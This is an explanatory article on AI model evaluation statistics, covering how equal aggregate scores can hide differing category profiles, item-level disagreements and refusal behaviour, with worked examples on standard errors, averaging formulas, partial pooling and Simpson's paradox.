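# Equal aggregate scores that hide different behaviour in AI model comparisons

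## What an overall score records and what it leaves out

An AI evaluation is a set of tasks used to measure what a model can do or how it behaves. Developers, buyers and regulators usually see the result as one number per model, such as 84% of exam questions answered correctly or 91% of harmful requests refused. Two models with the same score can still be weak in different subjects, fail on different questions, or differ in how consistently they answer a repeated question.

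### From answers to a single number

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) splits an evaluation into three operations: selecting the items, scoring the model on each, and aggregating the scores. An item is one test question or prompt. A scoring rule turns the model's response into a number, which in most tests is 1 or 0. The aggregate score summarises the item scores in a single number, usually their mean. This mean is the model's accuracy if 1 stands for a correct answer, or its refusal rate if 1 stands for declining a harmful request.

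Scoring a multiple-choice exam takes little judgement, because an answer either matches the key or does not. Deciding whether a reply is a refusal is harder, and testers do it in different ways. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which covers eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 models, lists a 520-item refusal test scored by string matching, an 802-item test scored by a trained classifier, and a 676-item test scored by another language model. It also includes a 1,318-item test of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, where a high refusal rate is a fault.

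Many tests sort their items into categories, such as school subjects or types of harm. One example is HarmBench, a collection of prompts designed to elicit harmful behaviour. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) uses 398 of its items: 100 on copyright, 67 on cybercrime, 65 on misinformation, 63 on illegal activities, 56 on chemical or biological harm, 25 on harassment and 22 on general harm. On HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, two language models grade each reply on a five-point scale. The leaderboard averages those grades into one HarmBench score, then averages that score with the results of four other datasets. A model's answers about chemical weapons are therefore averaged twice, along with its responses to requests for copyrighted text, before they reach the overall score.

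A model's scores in each category make up its category profile. Its behaviour distribution is a fuller record of how its outcomes spread across categories, across items, and across the different answers it gives to the same item. Many different distributions can produce the same aggregate score. On a ten-item test, for example, 120 different patterns of right and wrong answers give a score of seven.

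Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues argued in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (*Science*, 2023) that aggregate metrics limit understanding of where a system fails, and called for finer-grained reporting. Their example was a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy overall, but misclassified 0.8% of lighter-skinned men and 34.5% of darker-skinned women. In *Position*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) were still comparing the usual benchmark report to a single exam average without the item-level evidence behind it.

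### When two scores count as a tie

Two models that each refuse 320 of 400 harmful prompts have the same refusal rate, 80%. More often the rates differ slightly, such as 80% and 78%, and a reader has to judge whether the difference is meaningful.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random draw from a larger pool, so another draw would have produced a somewhat different score. The standard error is the typical size of that variation. For items worth 1 or 0 it is √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the score and n the number of items; at 80% and 400 items it is 2 points. The standard error of the gap between two models is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), here about 2.9 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed two-point gap, so the true gap could be anywhere from about −3.6 to +7.6 points. Because that range includes zero, the test cannot separate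 the models. It would need about 3,200 items to distinguish a two-point gap from zero at this level.

A tie is a pair of aggregate scores that are equal, or whose difference is too small to distinguish from sampling error. A tie of the second kind is weak evidence that two models are equally good, because almost any two models will tie on a small enough test.

When both models face the same items, Miller recommends working from the item-by-item differences. Whether the models tie then depends partly on how often their results differ on individual items, which the averages leave out. For scores of 1 and 0, the standard error of the gap is roughly √((d − g²)/n), where g is the gap, d is the share of items on which exactly one model succeeds, and n is the number of items. With the same two-point gap on 400 prompts, if the models differ on only 12 prompts, ten in favour of one and two in favour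 of the other, the interval runs from 0.3 to 3.7 points. This excludes zero, so they don't tie. If they differ on 160 prompts, 84 against 76, the interval runs from −4.2 to 8.2 and they tie. For a given gap, models that behave very differently are more likely to count as tied than models that behave alike.

Ties are common near the top of rankings, though how common depends on the statistical convention used. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, re-analysed a published comparison of nine older models on MMLU, an exam of 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, were not statistically significant after a correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons. Without the correction, each of the three exceeds 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for significance. Chandrahas had only the overall accuracies, and notes that a paired test could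 have found fewer ties but not more. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) treats the top of its leaderboard as a band of indistinguishable systems.

### Where tied models can differ

The coarsest difference an overall score can hide is between categories. Imagine a safety test with 50 prompts about cybercrime and 50 about harassment. Model A refuses 48 of the cybercrime prompts (96%) and 32 of the harassment prompts (64%), while Model B refuses 32 and 48. Both refuse 80 out of 100 overall, but a breakdown by category would make the difference obvious.

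Breaking a score down by category does not show which items within a category each model got right. Suppose two models each answer seven of ten chemistry questions correctly, but one misses questions 1 to 3 and the other misses questions 8 to 10. Both score 70% in chemistry, yet on six of the ten questions only one of them is right. Yang and Wang (2026) describe real models the same way in *Benchmark Illusion*, saying that comparable models may all get seven in ten right without getting the same seven.

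Such differences can follow a pattern that has little to do with the subject of the test. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) mapped the successes of 1,348 models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. Items that sat close together on the map often had the same correct answer, such as "Yes" or "No". A model that leans towards "Yes" and one that leans towards "No" can easily tie on a test with equal numbers of each answer, and a reader interested in reasoning ability would want to know about those leanings.

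Some differences between models with the same score appear only when a prompt is repeated. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one prompt can produce different answers. Suppose that, out of ten harmful prompts, Model A always refuses eight and always complies with the other two, while Model B refuses each prompt with probability 0.8 each time it is asked. Both have a refusal rate of 80%, and a single pass through the prompts will record an average of eight refusals for each. A user who tries every prompt ten times will get Model A to comply with two of them. Model B has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, chance of complying at least once with any given prompt, so the same user should expect it to comply with about nine.

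Answers can also vary without changing the score. For example, if two models are each asked ten times for a prime number between 100 and 200, one might answer "101" every time and the other might name ten different primes, and both would score ten out of ten.

Equal averages can also hide differences between tasks, as in a comparison by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) separated the variation between questions from the variation within repeated answers to one question. According to NIST's *New Report* announcement, a set of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one on spotting invalid arguments. The models answered each table question more consistently than each argument question,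 but their performance varied more across the table questions. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* collected one response per model and item, so its data cannot separate the two kinds of variation.

### When the difference matters

Someone choosing a model needs to know how their own tasks divide among the categories. If w_k is the share of their tasks in category k and a_k is the model's score there, the success rate they can expect is the sum of w_k × a_k over all categories. The overall score is the same kind of sum, but it uses the test's weights, which may treat either items or categories equally. If nine-tenths of a company's abusive traffic is cybercrime and one-tenth is harassment, Model A from the two-category example would refuse 93% of that traffic and Model B would refuse 67%.

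*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports a case in which the choice of model depended on the mix of questions in the test. Of 15 openly downloadable models, Qwen3-Next-80B was the best on a general test balanced by subject, but the smaller Qwen3-30B was the best on a test assembled for a legal chatbot.

A user can rely on the overall score when their mix of tasks matches the test's, the test items resemble their tasks, and all failures are about equally serious. The score is then the success rate to expect, even if the model does much better on some kinds of task than on others. Some tests' scores also change little when the mix changes. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) found that rebalancing the subdomains of BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, left scores comparatively stable, while rebalancing those of the medical benchmark PubMedQA shifted them substantially.

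Officials who approve a release can seldom rely on a test's mix of categories matching the requests a model will receive, because people who want to misuse the model choose what to ask and have good reason to look for its weakest category. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, suggests using mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk. But two models can also have the same worst-case score, as in the safety example, where the lowest category score of both is 64%. An official may well think that a gap on cybercrime calls for a different response from a gap on harassment.

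A new version of a model can score higher overall and still do worse on some items. Cacioli (2026) points out in *Beyond the Mean* that a two-point rise could reflect a slight improvement on every item, a large improvement on a few, or a mixture of improvements and deteriorations with a positive net effect. In the last case, some users get a worse product despite the better score. Developers also use overall scores to guide their work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes its overall score as an internal summary for comparing model variants and as a "hill-climbing target", a number that successive variants are supposed to raise.

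### What a "how often" claim must specify

Invented cases prove that tied models can differ. How often they do is an empirical question, and it has no definite answer until someone fixes a rule for what counts as a tie, a threshold for what counts as a sharp difference, and a population of comparisons. Written out, the rate is

P(D(A, B) > δ, given that A and B tie),

where the pair A and B comes from a stated population, D is some measure of how differently the two behave, and δ is the threshold. Published studies fill in these terms in ways that do not line up.

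| Study | Which models it compares as close | Measure of difference | Population | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and Wang | Both above 60% accuracy | Share of questions with different answers | Pairs of models with published answers to MMLU-Pro, a harder successor of MMLU | 16–38% |
| *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* | Overall accuracies within 5 points | Mean absolute gap across subject categories | Pairs among 15 open models, English items | Median 4.70 points, against a median overall gap of 1.24 |
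| Cacioli | Successive versions, 1.6 and 2.8 points apart | Share of items whose success rate over ten tries reliably changed | Two pairs of small models, 2,000 MMLU-Pro items | 21% and 28% |

None of these results is a rate as the formula defines it, because none of the three studies sets a δ and counts the pairs beyond it. The entries also mean different things. Two models above 60% may not be tied, since one could score 62% and the other 75%. Yang and Wang's measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, but Cacioli's would not, because it uses only whether each answer is correct. A five-point window is chosen for convenience and doesn't account for sampling error.

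The threshold δ needs to be chosen as carefully as the criterion for a tie, because category scores are based on fewer items and are noisier than the total. HarmBench has 25 harassment items, and Stewart and colleagues report that models pass about 67% of HarmBench items overall. At that rate, if the two models' results are independent, the 95% interval for the gap between their harassment scores extends about 26 points either way. If δ were ten points, two models with identical underlying refusal rates would be classed as sharply different almost half the time.

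## How the choice of average creates or breaks a tie

Several formulas can combine a model's category scores into a single number, and two models that tie under one can be far apart under another.

### Three summaries of one profile

Suppose a test has K categories and N items. Category k contains n_k items, and a model passes s_k of them, so its score there is a_k = s_k/n_k. Three common summaries are:

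- **Micro-average:** Σ s_k / N, which equals Σ (n_k/N) × a_k. Every item counts equally.
- **Macro-average:** (1/K) × Σ a_k. Every category counts equally, whatever its size.
- **Worst-category score:** the smallest a_k.

The table applies them to three invented models on a test of 1,000 items.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1 (800 items) | 90% | 96% | 84% |
| Category 2 (100 items) | 90% | 80% | 93% |
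| Category 3 (100 items) | 90% | 52% | 93% |
| Micro-average | 90% | 90% | 85.8% |
| Macro-average | 90% | 76% | 90% |
| Worst-category score | 90% | 52% | 84% |

A and B tie on the micro-average, although B fails almost half of category 3. On the macro-average they are 14 points apart, and A ties with C instead. C trails A by 4.2 points on the micro-average, more than the sampling margin of about 2.9 points for a difference between two such models.

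If g_k is the gap between two models in category k, their micro-averages are equal when Σ n_k × g_k = 0 and their macro-averages are equal when Σ g_k = 0. On this test, both conditions hold only if the models score the same in category 1 and their gaps in the other two categories are equal in size and opposite in sign. A model scoring 90, 98 and 82 would tie with A on both averages. It would also tie with a model scoring 90, 82 and 98 on all three summaries, so even reporting all three can leave the category scores undetermined.

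The terms come from the evaluation of classifiers, which are programs that assign labels to items. The categories in that case are the correct labels. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that labels 80 of 100 items correctly, for a micro-average of 80%. It finds only half the items in its weakest class, and the average of its class scores is 74.4%.

"Macro F1" can refer to two different formulas, whereas a macro-average of pass rates has only one meaning. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of items assigned to a class that belong to it) and recall (the share of items belonging to a class that are assigned to it). Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that some people average the F1 scores of the classes, while others average precision and recall across classes and then take the harmonic mean of the two averages.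 If a classifier gets 90 of 900 items right in one class and 90 of 100 in the other, its macro F1 is 0.18 by the first formula and 0.50 by the second. Opitz and Burst showed that the choice of formula can also change which classifier ranks higher.

### How different tied models can be

Suppose two models each pass a share a of the same items, and let x be the share that only the first one passes. Because their totals are equal, the share that only the second one passes is also x. Both models then pass a − x of the items, and both fail 1 − a − x. Neither quantity can be negative, so x can exceed neither a nor 1 − a. The share of items on which exactly one model passes is 2x, which gives the bound

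2x ≤ 2 × min(a, 1 − a).

If two models have the same score a and their successes are independent, each passes alone on a(1 − a) of the items, so exactly one model passes on 2a(1 − a) of them. At a score of 50%, this share is 50%, and the largest possible share is 100%. At 90%, the two figures are 18% and 20%, and at 99% both are about 2%.

Models that tend to get the same items wrong differ in correctness less often than models whose errors are independent. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP*, tested four large models on 253 Japanese questions and answers from investor relations. The models' accuracies ranged from 54% to 62%. With independent errors, two models at these accuracies would differ in correctness on about 49% of items, but the observed rates were 20–30%.

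A high overall score is a much weaker guarantee for a small category. Let f be the overall failure rate, w the category's share of the items, and r the failure rate inside the category. The category's failures amount to w × r of the whole test, and that cannot exceed f. So

r ≤ min(1, f/w).

A model with an overall failure rate of 1% can therefore fail half the items in a category that makes up 2% of the test. On a 10,000-item test, the model would fail 100 items, and all of them could fall in a category of 200. Stewart and colleagues used 398 HarmBench prompts, 22 of them on general harm. A model that failed 20 of the 398, or 5%, could have failed 20 of those 22.

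The inequality also gives the overall score needed to guarantee a category's performance by itself. Only an overall failure rate of 0.1% or lower guarantees a failure rate of at most 5% in a category with 2% of the items. The same limit applies to a macro-average, with w = 1/K. With 20 categories, a macro-averaged failure rate of 1% can include a category that fails 20% of the time.

### What each weighting values

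A micro-average counts every item equally, so a category's weight depends on how many items the test's creators happened to put in it. HarmBench's 100 copyright prompts together count almost twice as much as its 56 prompts on chemical and biological harm, though few people would consider copyright violations the greater danger.

Weighting categories equally makes the average depend on where someone drew the category boundaries, even though it looks fairer. If the creators of the 1,000-item test split category 1 into two categories of 400 items, and each model's pass rate is the same in both halves, the macro-averages change even though the models' answers don't. A's stays at 90%, B's rises from 76% to 81%, and C's falls from 90% to 88.5%.

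The worst-category score counts only a model's lowest-scoring category. B would still score 52% if it passed every item in the other two. The score suits risk assessment, but it doesn't rise when developers improve a model's results in other categories.

Other formulas fall between the ordinary mean and the worst-category score. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) writes the macro-average as a power mean, ((1/K) × Σ a_k^p)^(1/p). Setting p to 1 gives the ordinary mean, and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores more heavily. As p falls further, the result approaches the worst-category score. With the harmonic mean, A scores 90, B 71.2 and C 89.8.

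*Rigor in AI* (Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in recommender systems. Researchers can average prediction errors over ratings, users or items, and may reach contradictory conclusions about which system is best depending on the choice. Each option carries a tacit assumption about what developers should optimise. *Why only Micro-F1?* (2022) points out that developers can deliberately raise whichever average the evaluation uses by matching the class weights in training to those in the evaluation.

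When categories are weighted by expected use, whether two models tie depends on the user's mix of tasks. If a share u of the user's tasks falls in category 1 and the rest divides equally between the other two, model B passes 96u + 66(1 − u) percent of them. That equals A's 90% only when u is 0.8, the test's own mix. At u = 0.9 B passes 93%, and at u = 0.6 it passes 84%. For a safety test, the weights would be how common each kind of harmful request is in real use. If two models' published scores use different weights, one model can lead in every category and still trail overall, which is called a Simpson reversal.

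Expected use still treats a trivial failure and a disastrous one alike. To separate them, let u_k be the share of tasks in category k and c_k the cost of a failure there. The expected cost per task is

Σ u_k × c_k × (1 − a_k).

If the test's mix of categories stays the same and a failure in category 3 is ten times as severe as one elsewhere, the expected severity is 0.19 for A, 0.53 for B and 0.21 for C. A and C would tie if the ratio were 15. Reasonable people will choose different ratios, so readers need the published list of weights to interpret a severity-weighted score.

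### A better refusal decision that a flat mean hid

Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) encountered the problem in *From Evidence to Judgment*, where they trained models to answer questions from retrieved documents. The documents sometimes conflict, and sometimes they cannot support any answer, in which case the model should decline. Of the 736 test questions, 608 are answerable and 128 are not. The evaluation framework, CATS, has four components, which measure whether the model declines when it should, handles conflicting sources appropriately, makes claims the documents support, and reaches the right answer.

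Training made Qwen2.5-32B much better at deciding when to decline. With the longest of three prompts, its F1 score for refusals rose from 0.367 to 0.905. The published figures imply that the model declined 31 of the 128 unanswerable questions before training and all 128 afterwards. Wrong refusals of answerable questions rose from 10 to 27.

According to Mishra and colleagues, an unweighted mean of the four components almost entirely hides this improvement. The other three components changed by +0.032, −0.039 and +0.016, which nearly cancel out, so the result depends on how the refusal decision is measured. With the refusal F1, the mean of the published figures rises clearly, from 0.685 to 0.822. With decision accuracy, the share of all questions that the model correctly answered or declined, the mean rises only from 0.807 to 0.836, which is less than the benchmark's noise margin of 0.034.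 Most questions are answerable, so a model that never declines already has a decision accuracy of 0.826. The unweighted mean that hid the improvement presumably used a measure like decision accuracy.

Two other aggregates do show the improvement. Both score each question 0 if the model answers when it should decline or declines when it should answer. A correct refusal scores 1, and an answer to an answerable question gets a score that combines the other components. CATS-Prevalence averages these scores over all questions and rose from 0.574 to 0.661. CATS-Balanced gives equal weight to five types of conflict between documents and, within any type that has both answerable and unanswerable questions, equal weight to those two groups. It rose from 0.432 to 0.707.

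CATS-Balanced is so sensitive to refusals because the 17.4% of questions that call for one determine 40% of the score. Each of the five question types counts for one-fifth of the score, and in the four types that include such questions, they make up half of that fifth. A model that declined all of them correctly but never gave a usable answer to the other questions would score 0.400.

That weighting also creates a tie. Before training and with the same prompt, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.459 on CATS-Balanced and Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.432, a gap within the noise margin. The smaller model declined 81 of the unanswerable questions, but it also declined 169 of the answerable ones. On CATS-Prevalence, it scored far lower than the 32B model, at 0.450 against 0.574. Mishra and colleagues report the four components separately in their main results.

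### How often the formula changes a ranking

*Evaluation Scores Are Perishable Knowledge Claims* (Gilda and Gilda, 2026) ranks the 54 models on HELM Lite, a public leaderboard with ten tests, by their mean score and again by their lowest score. The two top fives have no model in common, and one model moves 21 places. Part of this difference arises because the tests are scored on different scales. A model's lowest score is often its translation score, which measures word overlap with a reference text and stays low even for good translations. Ranking by lowest score is therefore largely ranking by translation. Using the lowest score makes sense only if scores on different tests are comparable.

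On other leaderboards, changing the average hardly changes the ranking. *ATLAS* (2026), a test of how models handle long texts, compared arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means for 26 models. The rankings had correlations of at least 0.995, and no model moved more than three places. *PRISM-VLM* (2026) re-ranked 42 small models that interpret images, using an arithmetic mean, a geometric mean or the minimum, and each new ranking had a correlation of at least 0.94 with the original. *FinTrace* (2026), which tests how 13 models use financial tools, replaced the mean of nine measures with their median. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.974, which means that exactly one of the 78 pairs of models switched order.

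These results are good evidence that the choice of formula matters little for telling strong models from weak ones. They are weaker evidence about ties, because a correlation over a whole leaderboard depends mostly on pairs of models that are far apart. The two HELM Lite rankings had a correlation of 0.89 and still disagreed completely about the top five.

### The noise in category scores

The main objection to breaking scores down is that small categories give unreliable results. At a pass rate of 67%, the usual standard-error formula gives a 95% margin of error of about ±20 points for 22 items and ±9 for 100. Reaching ±5 takes about 340 items per category, or almost 2,400 for a test with seven categories.

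The simple formula is unreliable at these sample sizes, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (2025) advises against it. If a model passes all 22 items in a category, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, whereas the Wilson interval, a standard alternative for small samples, runs from 85% to 100%.

Related items make matters worse, because ten questions about one passage provide less information than ten questions about ten passages. Miller found that standard errors that account for such clusters can be more than three times as large as those that treat every item as independent. Even if they were only 1.6 times as large, 100 related items would give about the same precision as 39 independent ones.

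Small categories make a macro-average noisier. On the 1,000-item test, model A's micro-average has a margin of ±1.9 points and its macro-average has one of ±2.9. The worst-category score is also biased downward, because taking the minimum tends to pick a category that scored low by chance. If a model's true pass rate is 67% in each of ten categories, and each category is tested with 25 items, its lowest observed score will on average be about 53%, which a reader could easily mistake for a real weakness.

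In the investor-relations test that Chang and colleagues used, each model labelled 253 company answers on a five-point scale from strong refusal to strong commitment. Weak commitments made up 139 of the answers. Only two were strong refusals, so a model's accuracy on that class could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first by worst-class accuracy, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked first by accuracy over all items.

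Before ranking the models, Chang and colleagues decided to use a measure only if it met three conditions. The class that determines its value had to have at least 50 items, a model that always gives the most common label had to score at least 15 points below perfect, and the spread between models had to be at least as large as the measure's standard error. Worst-class accuracy failed on the number of items and the spread. Macro F1 passed because they counted all 253 items as its support, which seems generous, since the class with two items still counts for a fifth of the score. The 95% interval for Claude's macro F1 ran from 0.35 to 0.64.

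### Comparing categories without being misled

A tester who compares two models on many categories will find some differences by chance. If the models are equally good everywhere and the tester checks K separate categories at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^K, which is 30% for seven categories and 51% for fourteen, the number in MMLU-Pro.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Holm's version applies that stricter threshold to the smallest p-value, a slightly looser one to the next, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that misses its threshold. Both keep the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but they miss more real differences than uncorrected tests do. For two models at 67% with 22 items in a category, a significant gap must be about 28 points without a correction and 38 points with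 a Bonferroni correction for seven categories.

Comparing several models also raises the chance of a false alarm. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six older models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons, and three did afterwards. In a simulation with four equally good models, six uncorrected comparisons produced at least one false alarm 19% of the time. The rate would have been 26% if the comparisons had been independent, but some of them shared a model, so their false alarms tended to occur together. This reduction is smaller when the comparisons are between scores on separate categories, because each category contains different items.

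Mandujano Reyes recommends one overall test before any pairwise claims, and the same order works for categories. The tester first asks whether the gap between two models varies across categories at all. If g_k is the gap in category k, SE_k its standard error and ḡ the precision-weighted mean gap, the statistic is

Q = Σ (g_k − ḡ)² / SE_k².

Models A and B have identical micro-averages, but the gaps between them in the three categories are 6, −10 and −38 points, which gives a Q of about 62. With three categories, any Q above 6.0 is significant at the 5% level, so the evidence that their profiles differ is very strong.

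Testers can also get more precise comparisons from the items they have. Miller recommends comparing models item by item, which cancels out variation in question difficulty. In Mandujano Reyes's data, this reduced the standard error of a gap from about 1.6 points to 1.3. Averaging several answers to each question reduces it further. For a 164-item test with models near 50%, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a standard error for a paired comparison of 4 points with single answers and 1 to 2 points after averaging. However, repetition cannot make up for an unrepresentative choice of items, which may be the larger problem in a category of 22.

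Partial pooling is a compromise between trusting each category's own score and assuming that all categories are alike. Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, combine the observed score Z in a category with a prediction P, which they derive from the model's results elsewhere and from features of the category:

estimate = [V/(V + T)] × P + [T/(V + T)] × Z.

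V is the sampling variance of the observed score, and T measures how much true category scores tend to differ from their predictions. Suppose a model passes 10 of 22 items (45%), the prediction is 67%, and true scores typically differ from their predictions by 10 points. The prediction then gets a weight of 0.53, and the estimate is 57%. If the 45% came from 100 items, the weight would fall to 0.20 and the estimate would be 49%.

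Fogliato and colleagues tested the method by drawing small samples from large question sets and comparing its estimates with the scores on the full sets. Across four small language models and various multiple-choice tests, the method's mean squared error was on average 30% lower than that of raw category scores, and its confidence intervals were 20% narrower. The gains were largest in small categories. On BIG-bench's text-generation tasks, where most categories are large, the raw scores were slightly better.

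Survey statisticians developed these methods to estimate figures for small areas from national samples, and *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts them to AI tests. Medical statisticians also use them, and *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) compares several versions for patient subgroups in drug trials, where readers tend to over-interpret the most extreme results. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses partial pooling to decide which groups' results are still uncertain enough to justify using the remaining queries on them.

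Pooling lowers the average error by pulling the scores of unusual categories towards the prediction, which also makes a real weak spot look less severe. If the model in the example truly passes 45% of such items, the estimate of 57% understates the shortfall by about half. A safety tester should publish the raw count, 10 of 22, next to the pooled figure.

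## When one model wins every category and loses overall

A model can lead in every category and still trail overall. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, a name Colin Blyth introduced in 1972, citing a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson. With simple averages, it can happen only if the two models' overall scores weight the categories differently, which is usually easy to check.

### Berkeley's admissions and Simpson's tie

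The best-known example comes from graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. The six largest departments admitted 45% of the men who applied and 30% of the women. Yet four of the six admitted women at a higher rate than men, and the department with the most applicants admitted 82% of the women who applied and 62% of the men. Men had the higher overall rate because just over half of them applied to the two departments that admitted more than 60% of applicants, while only 7% of the women did.

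The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* recalculates the averages with the same weights for both sexes, using each department's share of all applicants. The men's rate becomes 39% and the women's 43%.

Men had the higher admission rate in two of the Berkeley departments, so the reversal is not strict. The size of the women's lead depends on the department weights applied to both sexes. It is about 7 percentage points if each department is weighted by its share of the men's applications, and it disappears if the women's shares are used instead.

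The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) reproduces Simpson's own figures for a medical treatment. With the treatment, 8 of 13 men (62%) and 12 of 27 women (44%) recovered. Without it, 4 of 7 men (57%) and 2 of 5 women (40%) recovered. The treated patients did better in both groups, but the overall recovery rate was 50% with and without treatment. Similarly, two models could have the same overall score even though one is better in every category.

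### Why a shared test cannot produce a reversal

Suppose two models answer the same items, and both overall scores are averages with the same category weights w_k, which are positive and add up to 1. Let a_k and b_k be the scores of models A and B in category k. The gap between their overall scores is

Σ w_k × a_k − Σ w_k × b_k = Σ w_k × (a_k − b_k).

If two models' category scores are averaged with the same positive weights, the difference between their overall scores is the weighted average of their differences in each category. If model A leads in every category, all of those differences are positive, so A must also lead overall. This holds for both micro- and macro-averages.

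If A and B tie on a shared test, the terms on the right add up to zero. Either the models score the same in every category, or A leads in some and B in others, and their leads cancel out.

Near-ties usually involve some cancellation too, with each model leading in some categories. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic*, all the models answered the same items. Among pairs with close overall scores, the median category gap was more than three times the median overall gap, whether the categories were subjects, skills or degrees of cultural specificity. If one model in each pair had led in every category, its average category lead would have been close to its overall lead. Sampling noise in the smaller categories explains part of the difference between the category and overall gaps.

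When the weights differ, the gap has two parts. If u_k are A's weights and v_k are B's, then

Σ u_k × a_k − Σ v_k × b_k = Σ u_k × (a_k − b_k) + Σ (u_k − v_k) × b_k.

The sum containing a_k − b_k is A's lead on its own mix of items. The sum containing u_k − v_k is the effect of the mix, and it is negative when B's score puts more weight than A's on categories where B scores higher. A reversal occurs when this negative effect outweighs A's lead, which requires the mixes to differ and the categories to vary in difficulty. No choice of weights can produce a reversal if A's worst category score is higher than B's best.

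The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations by Pavlides and Perlman which suggest that reversals occur in fewer than 3% of randomly generated tables. That figure is a poor guide to how often they occur in AI evaluations, where the mix of categories often differs between models for systematic reasons.

### Where different weights come from

Evaluators usually weight two models differently by accident, because the scoring program ignores refusals and answers it cannot read. Each model's score then covers only the questions it answered in a readable form, so a model that skips hard questions is scored on an easier test.

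Models also face different questions on arenas, websites where users write their own prompts and vote for the better of two answers, and in live traffic if a company sends its hardest requests to its strongest model. A similar imbalance reversed the overall result in a comparison of kidney stone treatments. Open surgery had a higher success rate than closed procedures for small stones (93% against 87%) and for large ones (73% against 69%), but a lower one overall (78% against 83%). This happened because doctors used open surgery more often for large stones, which both treatments cured less often. Large stones made up 263 of the 350 open surgery cases, but only 80 of the 350 closed procedure cases.

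Some models in the Arena data do much better in some categories than in others, so a favourable mix of prompts could raise their overall scores. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) analysed votes in which minimax-m1 won 138 of its 168 decided comparisons on mathematics, far above its win rate elsewhere. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. These contrasts are not reversals, and they would affect the ranking even if every model received the same prompts. If the mixes differed, a model that happened to receive more prompts from its best category would also rise in the ranking without being any better.

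An adaptive test gives models different mixes of questions by design. Each question depends on the model's previous answers, so stronger models get harder questions, and the raw percentages of correct answers are not comparable. Such tests have to estimate ability from both the answers and the difficulty of the questions.

Finally, two published scores on the same benchmark may come from different sets of tasks. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks, including SecBench. SecBench's developers describe a collection of 47,910 questions but have released only 3,000, and the audit could use only the 661 in English. A score on those 661 questions is not comparable with one on the full collection.

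### A model that declines the hard questions

Suppose a test has 500 easy and 500 hard questions. Model A answers all of them, while Model B answers all the easy ones but declines 400 of the hard ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 450 of 500 right (90%) | 440 of 500 right (88%) |
| Hard questions answered | 250 of 500 right (50%) | 45 of 100 right (45%) |
| Score on answered questions | 70.0% | 80.8% |
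| Score on all questions | 70.0% | 48.5% |
| Wrong answers | 300 | 115 |

When only answered questions are counted, A leads in both categories but trails by almost 11 points overall, which is a Simpson reversal. Half of the questions A answered were easy, compared with five-sixths of those B answered. If both models' category scores were weighted by A's mix of questions, A would lead by 3.5 points, but B's easier mix adds 14.3 points to B's overall score.

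B would have tied with A at exactly 70% if it had declined only 140 hard questions and still got 45% of the other 360 right, giving it 602 correct answers out of 860. A reader who saw only the two scores could not tell that A was better in both categories.

An evaluator can correct for the mix by giving easy and hard questions equal weight, which puts B at 66.5%. This figure may still be too high. If B can tell which questions it is likely to get wrong, the 100 hard questions it answered were probably easier for it than the 400 it declined.

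Counting every refusal as a failure treats declining as no better than a wrong answer. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a refusal earns nothing and a wrong answer loses c points. A then scores 700 − 300c and B scores 485 − 115c, so B scores higher if c is above about 1.16. A student checking quiz answers might reasonably prefer A, while a pharmacist looking up doses would probably prefer B.

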